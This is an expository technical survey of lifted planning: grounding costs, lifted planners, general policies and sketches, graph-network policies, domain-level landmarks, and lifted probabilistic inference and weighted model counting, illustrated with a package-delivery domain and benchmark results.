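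Real problems usually have several goals, and their width grows with the number of goals because the search has to track which packages have already arrived. Lipovetzky and Geffner therefore run IW until one more goal atom is true, without undoing those already achieved, and restart from that state. Delivering ten packages takes ten searches of width 2. This method solved 21 of 22 problems in Depots and 27 of 30 in Elevators, while the greedy search solved 11 and 16. In NoMystery, where trucks have limited fuel, the greedy search solved 6 of 20 problems and this method solved none, probably because an early delivery can use up fuel that a later one needs.

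Width depends on the description, just as heuristics do. If each state had its own atom, as in the flat description, every new state would make a new atom true, so IW(1) would discard only duplicates and would be the same as breadth-first search.

### When grounding becomes the bottleneck

These methods, as first designed, start by grounding the schemas. This takes little computation in Delivery, where schemas have two parameters, but with 100 objects a schema with six parameters can have 100⁶ = 10¹² ground actions. Planners omit actions ruled out by types, static atoms or unreachability, but the rest may still not fit in memory.

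The best-known example is Organic Synthesis, a domain about chemical reactions, with schemas that have many parameters. *Classical Planning as QBF without Grounding (extended version)* (2021) reports that two versions of Madagascar, a planner that grounds everything, solved none of the domain's original problems at the 2018 competition. A planner with a special strategy for partial grounding solved some, but ran out of memory during grounding on all the others.

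Lifted planners avoid this step. *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad* (Filipe and Behnke, 2026) dates the recent progress of these planners to a 2020 paper by Corrêa and colleagues, which treats a state as a small database and an action's preconditions as a query. To find the possible picks in a Delivery state, the planner queries for all o and x such that agent-at(x), at(o, x) and freehand are true. It looks up the agent's cell, say c2, and then the packages in c2. With ten packages on the 10 × 10 grid, it reads a few atoms and never lists the 1,000 ground picks. For schemas with more parameters, the order of the lookups matters, since a bad order can produce huge intermediate tables even when the final answer is short.

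Heuristics can use the same technique. Corrêa and colleagues later wrote the delete relaxation in Datalog, a rule language for databases. The rule for picking up is

```
hold(o) ← agent-at(x), at(o, x), freehand
```

The planner starts from the atoms of the current state and applies all the rules repeatedly. It never deletes an atom, so this process corresponds exactly to the relaxed problem. To avoid repeating work, each round uses only rule instances that involve an atom derived in the previous round.

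However, a planner that grounds at the start does so once, while a lifted planner must match rules with objects again in every state. Drexler, Joergensen and Seipp (2026), in *Parallel Lifted Planning via Semi-Naive Datalog Evaluation*, measured this in their lifted planner Tyr. In the longer runs where rule evaluation took most of the time, the FF heuristic alone accounted for 97.6% of it. Tyr therefore spreads the rules over several processor cores. With eight cores, most problems ran two to four times faster.

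Some planners translate the problem into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when a plan of at most a given length exists, and increase the length until a SAT solver finds a solution. LiSAT, by Höller and Behnke, uses separate variables at each step for the schema and for the object that fills each of its parameters. For the 10 × 10 grid with ten packages, this takes 3 variables for the schemas, 100 for each of two cells and 10 for the package, or 213 per step. One variable for every ground action would take 2,360 per step. But LiSAT does not represent states, so it has to link each precondition to every earlier step that might have made it true, and its formulas grow with the square of the plan's length.

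Filipe and Behnke keep the actions lifted and ground only part of the state. They use groups of atoms of which at most one can be true at a time. For example, a package is either in one cell or in the agent's hand. Their encoding replaces 101 separate variables for a package with a seven-digit binary number for the cell and a few variables that record whether the package is in a cell or in the hand. The formulas then grow in proportion to the plan's length.

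Planning is also hard when a state has thousands of possible actions, even if the planner can list them all, because it has to evaluate the result of each one. LazyLifted, the planner in *Leveraging Action Relational Structures for Integrated Learning and Planning* (2025), searches over actions with only some arguments filled in, so it can reject a poor choice for the first argument before considering the others. This greatly increased the number of problems solved in a set with very many possible actions per state, but did not help on ordinary competition problems.

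### Interchangeable objects

Lifted descriptions also make symmetry easier to see. No Delivery schema mentions a particular package, so if two packages are due at the same cell, swapping them throughout a state does not change its distance from the goal. A planner can treat such states as one. If all ten packages on the 10 × 10 grid have the same destination, this reduces the 1.1 × 10²² states to about 4.7 × 10¹⁵, a factor of more than two million. Lifted inference in probabilistic models uses the same kind of interchangeability.

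The novelty test in IW doesn't account for symmetry between interchangeable objects. Suppose the search has already reached a state where the agent holds p1. Picking up an identical p2 from the same cell instead makes the atom hold(p2) true for the first time, so IW(1) keeps the new state even though it is equivalent to the earlier one. *Symmetry-Invariant Novelty Heuristics via Unsupervised Weisfeiler-Leman Features* (2025) replaces atoms with features that don't depend on objects' names. A Weisfeiler–Leman procedure labels each object by the facts in which it occurs, then repeatedly refines the label using the labels of related objects. Interchangeable objects always get the same label.

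### Grounded and lifted planners compared

Drexler and colleagues compared their planner Tyr with Fast Downward, a mature planner that grounds each problem before searching, and with Powerlifted, the lifted planner of Corrêa and colleagues. All three used greedy search with the FF heuristic and had ten minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory per problem. The table shows how many problems each solved.

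| Problems | Number | Fast Downward | Powerlifted | Tyr, 1 core | Tyr, 8 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmarks | 990 | 622 | 487 | 494 | 506 |
| Hard-to-ground benchmarks | 902 | 605 | 679 | 751 | 781 |
| – Rovers | 40 | 14 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| – Blocksworld | 40 | 12 | 7 | 39 | 40 |
| – Organic Synthesis | 56 | 21 | 48 | 39 | 39 |
| – Genome Edit Distance | 312 | 312 | 306 | 303 | 311 |

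On ordinary problems, grounding takes little computation and the grounded planner clearly does better. The second set was chosen to be hard to ground, so lifted planners do better there, as expected. The size of their lead depends on the mix of domains. About a third of the problems in the set are from Genome Edit Distance, where Fast Downward solved everything, but in Rovers it solved 14 of 40 while the lifted planners solved all 40. Tyr solved 72 more problems than Powerlifted on a single core, so most of its lead doesn't come from parallel computing.

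Filipe and Behnke tested planners on a similar set of 882 hard-to-ground problems, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each. When the planner had to find a shortest plan, their best encoding solved 463 problems, LiSAT solved 427, the best lifted planner based on search solved 220, and Fast Downward solved 181. When any plan was acceptable, a version of Powerlifted that uses novelty solved 742, Fast Downward solved 611, and the new encoding solved 593.

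Filipe and Behnke also ran Fast Downward after a program had split large schemas into several smaller ones with fewer parameters. In Organic Synthesis, splitting raised the number of problems solved from 18 to 46 out of 56 when any plan was acceptable, although the chemistry was the same and the planner still grounded everything. In the Labyrinth domain, splitting lowered the number from 15 to 3 out of 20.

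## How policies and subgoals are written once for a whole domain

After solving a Delivery problem with ten packages, a planner starts from scratch on one with eleven. A person would solve both the same way, by fetching the packages one at a time. A general policy is a written strategy of this kind that a program can follow in every instance of a domain, usually without search.

### A policy without names

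A policy written as a table that lists an action for each state, such as pick(p1, c2) when the agent and p1 are both in c2, works only for the instance it was written for. Another instance may have no p1, or may have states that the table doesn't list. Geffner and Bonet point out that the instances of a domain share no common set of ground actions, and that the number of actions available in a state has no upper bound across instances. Naming only the action schema helps little, because "move" doesn't specify which neighbouring cell to enter.

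Geffner's policy for Delivery mentions no objects at all. It describes a state by four features, which are functions that have a value in every state of every instance:

- H: whether the agent is holding a package
- p: the distance to the nearest undelivered package, which is 0 while the agent holds one
- t: the distance to the target cell
- n: the number of undelivered packages, including one in the agent's hand

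The policy has four rules:

```
1.  {¬H, p > 0}         ↦  {p↓, t?}         go to the nearest package
2.  {¬H, p = 0}         ↦  {H}              pick it up
3.  {H, t > 0}          ↦  {t↓}             go to the target
4.  {H, n > 0, t = 0}   ↦  {¬H, n↓, p?}     drop it
```

The conditions on the left side of a rule can only test whether a yes-or-no feature is true and whether a number is zero or positive in the current state. The right side describes a change, where ↓ means the number must fall, ↑ means it must rise, and ? means it may change in any way or stay the same. Any feature that the right side leaves out must keep its value. A transition is good if it fits at least one rule, and the agent may take any good transition.

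In the three-cell corridor, with the agent starting in c1, p1 in c2, p2 in c3 and both packages due in c1, the policy produces this run:

| Step | H | p | t | n | Rule | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | move to c2 |
| 2 | no | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | pick p1 |
| 3 | yes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | move to c1 |
| 4 | yes | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | drop p1 |
| 5 | no | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | move to c2 |
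| 6 | no | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | move to c3 |
| 7 | no | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | pick p2 |
| 8 | yes | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | move to c2 |
| 9 | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | move to c1 |
| 10 | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | drop p2 |

The rules leave only one choice at each step. At step 2, for example, the agent could also walk on to c3, but rule 2 requires H to become true. At step 6, going back to c1 would raise p.

Rule 1 needs "t?" to allow t to change, because walking towards a package usually changes the distance to the target as well. *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision* (Francès, Bonet and Geffner, 2021) discusses a version for a single package that fails because its first rule mentions only the fall in p. In the corridor, that version would not let the agent take its first step, which raises t from 0 to 1.

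### Proving that the policy finishes

A policy solves an instance exactly when it is closed, safe and acyclic. It is closed if every non-goal state it reaches has a good transition. It is safe if it never reaches a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable. It is acyclic if the agent never returns to a state it has already visited.

Cycles are the hardest to rule out, since they may be of any length. Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, give a test that looks only at the rules and so covers every instance at once. It orders the features so that each one can be shown to stop changing once an earlier one has stopped. For the Delivery policy, the argument is as follows:

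1. No rule raises n, and n cannot fall below zero, so n changes only finitely often.
2. Rule 4 always lowers n. While n stays the same, only rules 1 to 3 apply, and under these H can only change from false to true and p can only fall. So H and p also change only finitely often.
3. Rule 1 always lowers p and rule 2 always changes H. Once n, H and p have settled, only rule 3 remains, and it lowers t every time, so it must stop too.

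The proof only needs the numerical features to have whole, non-negative values that are bounded in each instance, so it does not depend on the grid or on what the features mean. It would fail in Blocksworld for a policy that picks up a block above the target block and then puts it down anywhere, because the agent could keep putting the same block back for ever.

An older test, Sieve, is more thorough but takes time exponential in the number of features. The new test takes polynomial time but rejects some policies that do terminate. Neither test shows that a policy is closed or safe. The Delivery policy, for example, gets stuck if a wall cuts a package off from the agent, because no move brings the agent closer. Its correctness therefore still depends on which instances belong to the domain.

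### Learning features and rules

Geffner wrote the Delivery policy by hand. A learner has to find both the features and the rules, starting from the domain's predicates and a few small instances.

It begins by generating a large pool of candidate features with a grammar taken from description logic, a family of logics for describing classes of objects. The grammar builds sets of objects and sets of pairs. For example, the predicate at(o, x) supplies the pairs of each package and its cell, and a second copy, at_g, supplies the pairs that the goal requires. One grammar rule collects the objects for which two sets of pairs agree, another takes the complement of a set, and the number of objects in a set is a feature. Together these give n, the number of objects that are not where the goal requires them to be. At the start of the corridor example, at pairs p1 with c2 and p2 with c3, while at_g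 pairs both with c1. The two disagree for p1 and p2 and agree for the cells, which are never the first member of a pair, so n is 2. Another kind of feature counts the steps between two sets of objects along a relation such as adj, which gives p and t.

The learner generates features whose defining expressions are within a size limit. It discards any feature that has the same value in every training state as one with a smaller expression.

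Francès and colleagues then turn the choice of features and good transitions into one logical problem for a Max-SAT solver, which satisfies a set of constraints at the lowest cost. The constraints are:

- every state that is neither a goal nor a dead end has a good transition;
- every good transition lowers a number attached to the states, which rules out cycles;
- no good transition leads to a dead end;
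- some chosen feature tells goal states from other states;
- if one transition is good and another is not, some chosen feature changes differently in the two.

The last constraint allows each good transition to be turned into a rule that records which features were zero or false beforehand and how each feature changed. The solver minimises the total complexity of the chosen features, in the hope that a simple policy that works on the training instances will work elsewhere. If the pool contains features for a policy that solves the training instances, the solver will find one.

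In 2021, this method learned policies for nine classes of problems from one to three small instances each. The policies had two to five features and one to seven rules. For Blocksworld, training on problems with five blocks gave a one-rule policy that solved all 100 test problems, which had 10 to 30 blocks. Francès and colleagues proved by hand that this policy was correct. Delivery took the solver longest, at 51 minutes in total. Its two training instances, on grids no larger than 4 × 4, had 42,473 transitions between them. None of the other eight classes took more than 80 seconds.

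The learned policy for Spanner has two rules, which together make the agent pick up every spanner on the way. In a location with no spanner or nut, the agent moves on. Anywhere else, it picks up a spanner or tightens a nut. The first rule permits any move, so it works only because the corridor is one-way. If a designer added a schema for walking back, the agent could wander between two empty locations for ever, even though the old schemas would still be correct. A policy is therefore harder to reuse than the domain it was learned from, because a change to one schema can invalidate the whole policy.

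*Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) extends the Max-SAT method to actions with several possible outcomes.

### Larger pools, fewer guarantees

The Max-SAT method needs the complete state graph of every training instance, and its pools had fewer than 2,000 features. Bonet and Geffner's 2025 method avoids both limits by using an ordinary planner to choose the good transitions, so the learner only has to choose features. It treats this as a hitting-set problem. Each requirement, such as "something must change in this transition", has a set of features that would meet it, and the learner looks for a collection with low total weight that includes at least one feature from each set.

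The algorithm repeatedly picks the feature that satisfies the most unmet requirements relative to its cost. It considers only features that let the policy pass the termination test, so the policy can never cycle. It then runs the policy. If the agent gets stuck, the planner supplies a good transition from that state. If the agent reaches a dead end, the transition that led there becomes a bad example, which the features must distinguish from all good transitions. The algorithm then chooses features again.

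Geffner and Bonet report that this method learned policies for 21 domains or restricted versions of domains, choosing features from pools of up to about 262,000. For Delivery, it took 135 seconds and generalised from 23 transitions in its final round to a policy with four features and five rules. The policy for Sokoban on a 7 × 7 board with one box is longer, with 15 features and 50 rules, and took almost eight hours to learn.

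The method failed on 14 other domains. It ran out of time on three of them, including a version of Blocksworld, although the Max-SAT method had learned a one-rule policy for a similar version in 80 seconds. Geffner and Bonet attribute the failures mainly to pools that could not express the necessary features. The method could often solve a restricted version of a domain that it could not solve in full. For example, it solved Logistics with one truck and Logistics with one package, but not Logistics as a whole.

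Moose, another recent program, does not use a pool. It finds a shortest plan for one goal atom at a time and works backwards through the plan to find which facts each step needed. It then replaces the objects with variables, which turns the plan into a rule with a sequence of actions. Moose is guaranteed to succeed in a class of domains where the goal atoms are independent and each takes a bounded number of steps. Delivery is outside this class because a package may be any number of cells away.

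### Sketches: rules for subgoals

The Delivery policy needs the features p and t only for finding the way, which a small search could do instead. A policy sketch uses rules of the same form, but a rule now describes a subgoal that may take many steps to reach. Geffner gives a sketch for Delivery with a single rule:

```
{n > 0}  ↦  {n↓}
```

From any state with undelivered packages, the planner has to reach some state with fewer. Each of these subproblems has width at most 2, so IW(2) can solve it. A sketch with two rules divides the work further:

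```
{¬H}         ↦  {H}
{H, n > 0}   ↦  {¬H, n↓}
```

Under the two-rule sketch, the agent first picks up a package, then delivers it. Both subproblems have width 1, because a chain of single atoms (the agent's successive cells, followed by holding or delivering the package) leads to each subgoal. The one-rule sketch treats the whole delivery of each package as one subproblem, as Lipovetzky and Geffner's planner did. On the 10 × 10 grid with ten packages, its searches keep up to about 6.2 million states in total. The two-rule sketch needs twenty searches of at most about 1,100 states each, or about 22,000 in total.

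A sketch leaves part of the work to a planner, which needs the action schemas. The sketch can be shorter than a policy and remains usable after more changes to the domain. If someone adds doors that the agent must open, the features H and n keep their meaning and the two rules still describe sensible subgoals, although the searches may become wider. Drexler, Seipp and Geffner have written sketches by hand and also learned them from small instances.

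### Policies inside graph neural networks

Policies can also be reused without explicit features. In the relational graph networks that Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner introduced for planning, each object has a vector, as in DIAS, and each predicate has one small network. In each of a fixed number of layers, the predicate's network combines the vectors of the objects in each true atom and passes the result back to those objects. The number of parameters therefore depends on the domain and not on the number of objects. After the last layer, the model adds up the vectors and estimates the number of steps to the goal, and the policy moves to the neighbouring state with the lowest estimate.

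Geffner and Bonet report tests on instances larger than those used for training. The Delivery network trained on instances with 12 to 20 objects and solved all 15 test problems, which had 29 to 85 objects, with plans of optimal length. Across eight domains, the policies solved 209 of 269 problems, or 243 when they also avoided states they had already visited. In Logistics, the policy solved none of the 28 problems without this check and 17 with it, but the plans were nearly ten times as long as the shortest ones, so the network gave little useful guidance there.

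#### What two variables can express

Graph networks of this kind fail in Logistics because they can distinguish only what formulas in C2 can distinguish, where C2 is the fragment of first-order logic with two variables and counting. C2 can express "cell x has at least five neighbours with a package" using x and one other variable for the neighbour. It can also express "x is within three steps of a package", because a formula can reuse a variable once it has finished with the previous cell.

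In Logistics, trucks carry packages within a city and aeroplanes carry them between cities. A package needs a flight only if its present location and its destination are in different cities. A formula that checks this needs three variables, because it must refer to the package, the city and the destination at the same time. The grammars for symbolic features cannot express this check unless designers extend them, for example by adding a rule that composes two relations.

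Adding atoms to the states is sometimes enough to fix this. With atoms for compositions in Logistics and for chains of any length in Spanner, the networks solved all the test problems in both domains. A more general remedy is to give vectors to pairs of objects, which takes more computation. In a later set of tests, Ståhlberg and colleagues' adjustable version of this raised the number of solved Logistics problems from 10 to 20 out of 20 but lowered it in Gripper from 18 to 11 out of 18, since a network that can express a policy does not always learn it.

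#### Why optimal policies may not exist

Another obstacle is the wish for shortest plans. Geffner and Bonet describe a grid domain where an agent must collect rewards. A policy with two features and two rules solves every instance by always going to the nearest reward, but its routes are not always the shortest. Suppose an agent in a corridor has rewards one and five cells to its right and two cells to its left. Going to the nearest reward each time takes 1 + 3 + 7 = 11 moves, while going left first takes 2 + 7 = 9.

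Finding the shortest route through all the rewards on a grid is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. Following a policy that used features computable in polynomial time and always took an optimal step would solve this problem in polynomial time, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The argument applies whether the policy is a set of rules or a neural network, and it extends to any domain where finding shortest plans is NP-hard.

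Researchers therefore do not insist on optimality in such domains. The Max-SAT method accepts policies whose plans are up to twice the optimal length. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner train the networks with a loss that only requires each state's estimate to be at least one more than the lowest estimate among its neighbours, which is enough to guarantee progress towards the goal.

Reinforcement learning runs into the same limits. In 2023, the same three researchers trained graph networks by policy gradient, a method that adjusts the probabilities of choices according to how well they turn out. The network assigns probabilities to the possible next states, not to actions, because the set of actions differs between instances. Two versions solved 192 and 193 of 220 test problems. One of them solved 17 of 22 Logistics problems, but on those where the optimum was known, its plans were 77 times as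 long as the shortest ones. The researchers attributed the poor results to C2, the number of layers and the conflict with optimality, and did not think a different learning algorithm would fix them.

### Lookahead, and a comparison with LAMA

A neural policy can also leave navigation to a small search, as a sketch does. In *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies*, Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026) run IW(1) from the current state and let a network choose among all the states it reaches. The agent jumps to the chosen state and repeats the process. In Delivery with n packages, 2n jumps are enough on a grid of any size, as with the two-rule sketch, but the network has to learn which jumps are useful because nobody has written the sketch. The lookahead also passes through states that the network would otherwise have to evaluate one by one, so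 it can use simpler features.

Lookahead is hard to scale because it may reach thousands of states, and earlier versions ran the network on each one separately. The new version puts all the states into a single graph and represents each one only by the atoms that differ from the current state. Models that had needed more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory could then train with at most 4.

The second change makes the search smaller. The novelty test in IW(1) treats at(o, x) as a separate atom for each package in each cell. Abstracted IW(1) replaces all but one of an atom's objects with their types. So at(p1, c2) becomes "p1 is in some cell" and "some package is in c2", and the search keeps the state if either is new. Atoms that the goal mentions are not abstracted. On the 10 × 10 grid with ten packages, this reduces the 1,111 atoms to about 230. The search is no longer guaranteed to solve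 every problem of width 1.

Aichmüller and colleagues tested the method on the 900 problems from the 2023 competition for learning planners and compared it with LAMA, a strong classical planner that searches each problem without prior learning.

| Domain (90 problems each) | Learned policy with lookahead | LAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 57 |
| Spanner | 90 | 30 |
| Miconic | 90 | 90 |
| Satellite | 88 | 90 |
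| Transport | 86 | 72 |
| Ferry | 80 | 74 |
| Rovers | 67 | 78 |
| Childsnack | 64 | 36 |
| Sokoban | 13 | 44 |
| Floortile | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 668 | 586 |

The Blocksworld network trained on problems with at most 20 blocks and solved problems with up to 488. The method needed both abstraction and the new encoding, solving 529 problems without abstraction and 457 without the new encoding. The comparison slightly favours the policy because the reported result is the best from tests of the five best versions of each network. It also covers only the number of problems solved, not the lengths of the plans.

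The policy does badly where a domain has no simple strategy. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so it is unlikely that any fast policy solves all of it. The training method reuses failed attempts by treating whatever they achieved as the goal, but this rarely teaches the precise sequences needed to avoid dead ends in Floortile, where the painting robots can easily block their own way. The number of possible actions can also be a limit. In the hardest Childsnack problems, a single state can have tens of millions of them, and just listing them takes up to ten minutes.

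### Landmarks for a whole domain

LAMA gets much of its guidance from landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan for a problem. For example, the agent must hold p1 to deliver it. Ordinary landmarks are ground atoms, so LAMA has to recompute them whenever someone adds a package or changes the target cell.

Hanou, Dumančić and de Weerdt (2026), in *Revisiting Landmarks*, write landmarks with the same kind of features that general policies use. Their graph for Delivery has four landmarks: an empty truck is at a cell with an undelivered package, the truck is carrying a package, it is at that package's target, and it is empty again at the target with the package there. A loop leads from the last landmark back to the first while undelivered packages remain. With three packages, the graph shows from the start that a planner has to reach twelve landmarks, and the planner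 can use the number not yet reached as a heuristic. Since the landmarks only guide a search, an imperfect graph slows the planner down but usually does not make a problem unsolvable.

With landmark graphs that the researchers built by hand, a planner solved all 30 test problems in Delivery, all 30 in Childsnack and all 57 in Ferry, although Ferry also needed features that measure the distance to the next landmark. The same planner with the additive heuristic solved 29, 4 and 49 respectively. On the Delivery problems that both versions solved, the landmarks reduced the average number of states explored from 17,723 to 190.

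Learning the graphs from example plans worked much less well. Given five solved instances per domain, the program found a graph with a loop in only 5 of 20 domains, and without a loop the landmarks help little on larger instances. The learned Delivery graphs solved at most 12 of the 30 problems. A learned graph solved more problems than the additive heuristic in only one domain, about delivering newspapers, where it solved 13 against 10.

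Hanou and colleagues also turned the four-rule Delivery policy into a landmark graph, which solved 6 of the 30 problems. They concede that the comparison with sketches is unfair. The low score reflects the translation more than the rules, because an agent that follows the policy directly does not have to search.

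## First-order probabilistic models and shared parameters

A general policy applies the same rules to ten packages or to eleven. First-order probabilistic models extend this reuse to probabilities and weights. All the objects that fit a rule share its probability or weight, so a learner can estimate that number from all of them at once. But a number learned from small groups of objects can give absurd predictions for large ones. The action schemas of Delivery do not have this problem.

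### One number for many objects

Plate models, like ProbLog and Markov logic, use the same parameter for many objects, but they show this sharing in a diagram. A plate is a rectangle drawn around the part of a Bayesian network that repeats for each object.

Suppose a model of a school has a plate for pupils, which contains the variable "ill". An arrow leads into the plate from "flu season". Each copy of "ill" has this one parent, so a table with two probabilities, one for the flu season and one for the rest of the year, is enough for any number of pupils. Another arrow leads out of the plate, from "ill" to "school closes". "School closes" has as many parents as the school has pupils, so the model needs a rule that accepts any number of parents. Kazemi, Buchman and colleagues proposed one in *Relational Logistic Regression*. The rule computes a score for the school, for example −2 plus 0.5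 for each ill pupil, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into the probability that the school closes.

Planning has languages of this kind too. PPDDL, an extension of PDDL for the 2004 planning competition, attaches probabilities to effects. For a gripper that fails one time in ten, the pick schema becomes:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?o - package ?x - cell)
  :precondition (and (agent-at ?x) (at ?o ?x) (freehand))
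  :effect (probabilistic 0.9
    (and (hold ?o) (not (at ?o ?x)) (not (freehand)))))
```

RDDL, the Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language, uses a formula for each predicate that can change, instead of add and delete lists. The formula gives the probability that an atom of that predicate will be true at the next step. RDDL can therefore describe changes that no action causes, such as a door that opens by itself. In a standard RDDL example, an administrator decides which computers to reboot, and a running computer's chance of staying up depends on the share of its neighbours that are running. The same formula applies to every computer in any network.

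### Learning from everyone at once

Suppose a survey finds asthma in 40 of 100 smokers. If all smokers share one probability, the estimate is 0.40, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 0.05. If each person had a separate probability, the learner would estimate each one from a single observation, so every estimate would be 0 or 1, and the learner would have no estimate for anyone outside the survey.

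Pooling helps even more with rules about pairs. A hundred people form 9,900 ordered pairs, so if one person influences another with probability 0.2, independently for each pair, the standard error of the estimate is only 0.004. Jaeger and Schulte (2018) point out in *Inference, Learning, and Population Size* that when the data include every relation, the best-fitting ProbLog probabilities are the observed frequencies. Estimation is harder if a survey records who smokes but not who influenced whom, because many combinations of influences could explain the same smokers. Real friendships are also not independent, so 9,900 pairs drawn from 100 people contain less information than 9,900 unrelated pairs.

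Pooling assumes that the same probability governs all the cases. Jaeger and Schulte describe a model that uses one parameter for the chance that an object is red and for the chance that an edge links two objects. Suppose 50 of 100 objects are red and there are no edges. Fitted to the whole world, the parameter is about 0.005, because the 10,000 missing edges far outnumber the 50 red objects. Fitted to random samples of two objects, it is 1/6. With two separate parameters, both methods give 1/2 for red and 0 for edges.

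Learning a weight in Markov logic also pools the formula's groundings, although the weight is not a frequency. The learner raises the weight if the data contain more true groundings than expected under the current model, and lowers it if they contain fewer. Calculating the expected number takes a lot of computation. Richardson and Domingos tested their method on a database about a university department, with 4.1 million possible ground atoms, of which 3,380 were true. They estimated that learning by random sampling would take 20 to 400 days. Instead, they chose the weights that best predict each atom from its neighbours in the ground network, which took 16 minutes.

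Four volunteers wrote 96 formulas for this test, such as "if a student is an author of a paper, so is her advisor". The formulas contradicted one another, which would make a purely logical description useless, but weights can accommodate contradictions. Richardson and Domingos trained the model on four of the department's five research areas and tested it by predicting who advised whom in the fifth. It was more accurate than the formulas without weights and two purely probabilistic learners. The model can make predictions about people in the fifth area only because its weights belong to formulas with variables.

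### Counting instead of listing

Writing one rule for many objects keeps the model short, but a program that grounds the rule first, making a copy for each object or combination of objects, still has to process all the copies. Lifted inference avoids much of this work by treating interchangeable objects as a group.

In a school with 20 pupils, a table that gives the chance of closing for every combination of ill and healthy pupils has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. Under the logistic rule, however, the chance depends only on how many pupils are ill, and there are only 21 possible numbers, from 0 to 20. If each pupil is independently ill with probability 0.3, the chance that the school closes is

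P(closes) = Σ (20 choose k) · 0.3^k · 0.7^(20−k) · 1/(1 + e^(2 − 0.5k))

with k running from 0 to 20, which gives 0.69. The binomial coefficient (20 choose k) is the number of table entries that each term replaces. For three ill pupils, it is 1,140.

The same approach works for relations. Take the Markov logic rule that friends either both smoke or both don't, with weight 1.1, and apply it to n people. For 20 people, there are 20 atoms about smoking and 400 about friendship, so there are 2⁴²⁰ possible worlds. The calculation groups them by the number k of smokers:

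1. If two people have the same habit, the rule holds whether or not they are friends. The two possibilities have equal weight, which gives a factor of 1 + 1 = 2.
2. If their habits differ, being friends breaks the rule and makes the world e^1.1 ≈ 3 times less probable. The factor is 1 + 1/3, which is two-thirds as large.
3. There are 2k(n − k) ordered pairs with different habits, and (n choose k) ways to choose the smokers.

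The total weight of the worlds with k smokers is therefore proportional to

(n choose k) · (2/3)^(2k(n−k))

For 20 people, 21 such terms replace the 2⁴²⁰ worlds.

The general form of this problem is weighted first-order model counting, which means computing the total weight of all worlds in which a sentence is true. In a simple unweighted example from *Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (Beame, Gribkoff and colleagues, 2014), the sentence "for every x there is a y with R(x, y)" is true in (2^n − 1)^n worlds, because each of the n objects can be related to any nonempty set of objects. With three objects, that is 343 of the 512 worlds.

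They also describe how to convert Markov logic into model counting. Suppose a rule makes a world three times as probable for each grounding that is true. The conversion adds a new predicate N, requires that either the rule or N is true for every grounding, and gives each true N-atom a weight of 1/2 and each false one a weight of 1. Where the rule is false, N must be true, so the weight is 1/2. Where the rule is true, N can be true or false, so the total weight is 1/2 + 1 = 3/2, which is three times as much.

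### Two variables and three

The smoking example was easy because its rule mentions only two people at a time. Each person belongs to one of two cells, smokers or non-smokers, and a pair's contribution depends only on the cells of its members. A program can count this way for any sentence with two variables, since it needs only the number of objects in each cell. For a fixed number of cells, there are polynomially many ways to distribute n objects. According to *Complexity of Weighted First-Order Model Counting in the Two-Variable Fragment* (2024), Van den Broeck proved in 2011 that counting takes polynomial time in the number of objects when both variables are universally quantified ("for every"), and a 2014 paper extended this to all two-variable sentences.

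Beame and colleagues proved that the counting problem for some sentence with three variables is #P₁-complete. #P₁ contains the counting problems whose only input is a size, and researchers think it very unlikely that all of them can be solved in polynomial time, as they could be if this one were. Some Markov logic rules use three variables, such as Richardson and Domingos's rule that friends of friends are friends. Counting is still easy for some three-variable sentences. *Weighted model counting beyond two-variable logic* (2018) classifies sentences by their quantifiers, the "for every" and "there is" at the front. Sentences with fewer than three quantifiers are always tractable, and each pattern of three or more includes an intractable sentence.

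Later work has added other conditions to two-variable logic, such as requiring that every person has exactly three friends, or that a relation is a tree, contains no cycles, or puts the objects in order. *Weighted First Order Model Counting for Two-variable Logic with Axioms* (Kuang, Kůla and colleagues, 2025) shows that model counting is #P₁-hard with two separate orderings of the objects, but stays polynomial if the sentence can use one ordering in full and only the "next object" relation of the other. *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic* (Sun, Klipfel and colleagues, 2026) adds conditions about remainders, such as "every person has an even number of friends".

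A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. The best earlier bound for counting the graphs on n nodes in which every node has three neighbours grew as n²⁰, and the algorithm of Sun and colleagues reduced it to n⁸. With five neighbours per node, two earlier programs could not get beyond 35 and 44 nodes, while the new one handled substantially larger graphs. These bounds also treat the first-order sentence as fixed. *Solving Combinatorial Counting Problems with Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (2026) notes that the problem is #P-complete, even with two variables, if the sentence is part of the input.

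Lifted inference also depends on objects being interchangeable, and evidence can make them different. If a school knows which pupils have had a vaccine, the program has to split the pupils into two groups. Facts about single objects don't make the problem much harder, because they only add groups. But a complete list of who is friends with whom may distinguish every person from every other. Beame and colleagues note that lifted methods still work if the evidence has low Boolean rank, which roughly means that a few group memberships are enough to reconstruct the facts about pairs.

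### When the group grows

With a bias of −2 and a weight of 0.5 per ill pupil, the probability that a school closes is 0.27 with 2 ill pupils and 0.95 with 10. This could fit data from village schools with 20 pupils well. But in a school with 1,000 pupils, ten are probably ill on an ordinary winter's day, and the rule still predicts that the school will almost certainly close. Similarly, in the ProbLog model of smoking, a person's chance of smoking rises from 0.44 with one smoking friend to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.92 with ten.

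In Markov logic, even people whom nobody has observed affect the predictions. If Anna and Bob are the only people, the total weights for zero, one and two smokers are 1, 8/9 and 1, so they have the same habit with probability 0.69. With 20 people, a single smoker differs from 19 others, and the factor of 2/3 applies 38 times, once for each ordered pair with different habits. Although the rule's weight hasn't changed, the model now gives a probability of only about four in a million that the group contains both smokers and non-smokers.

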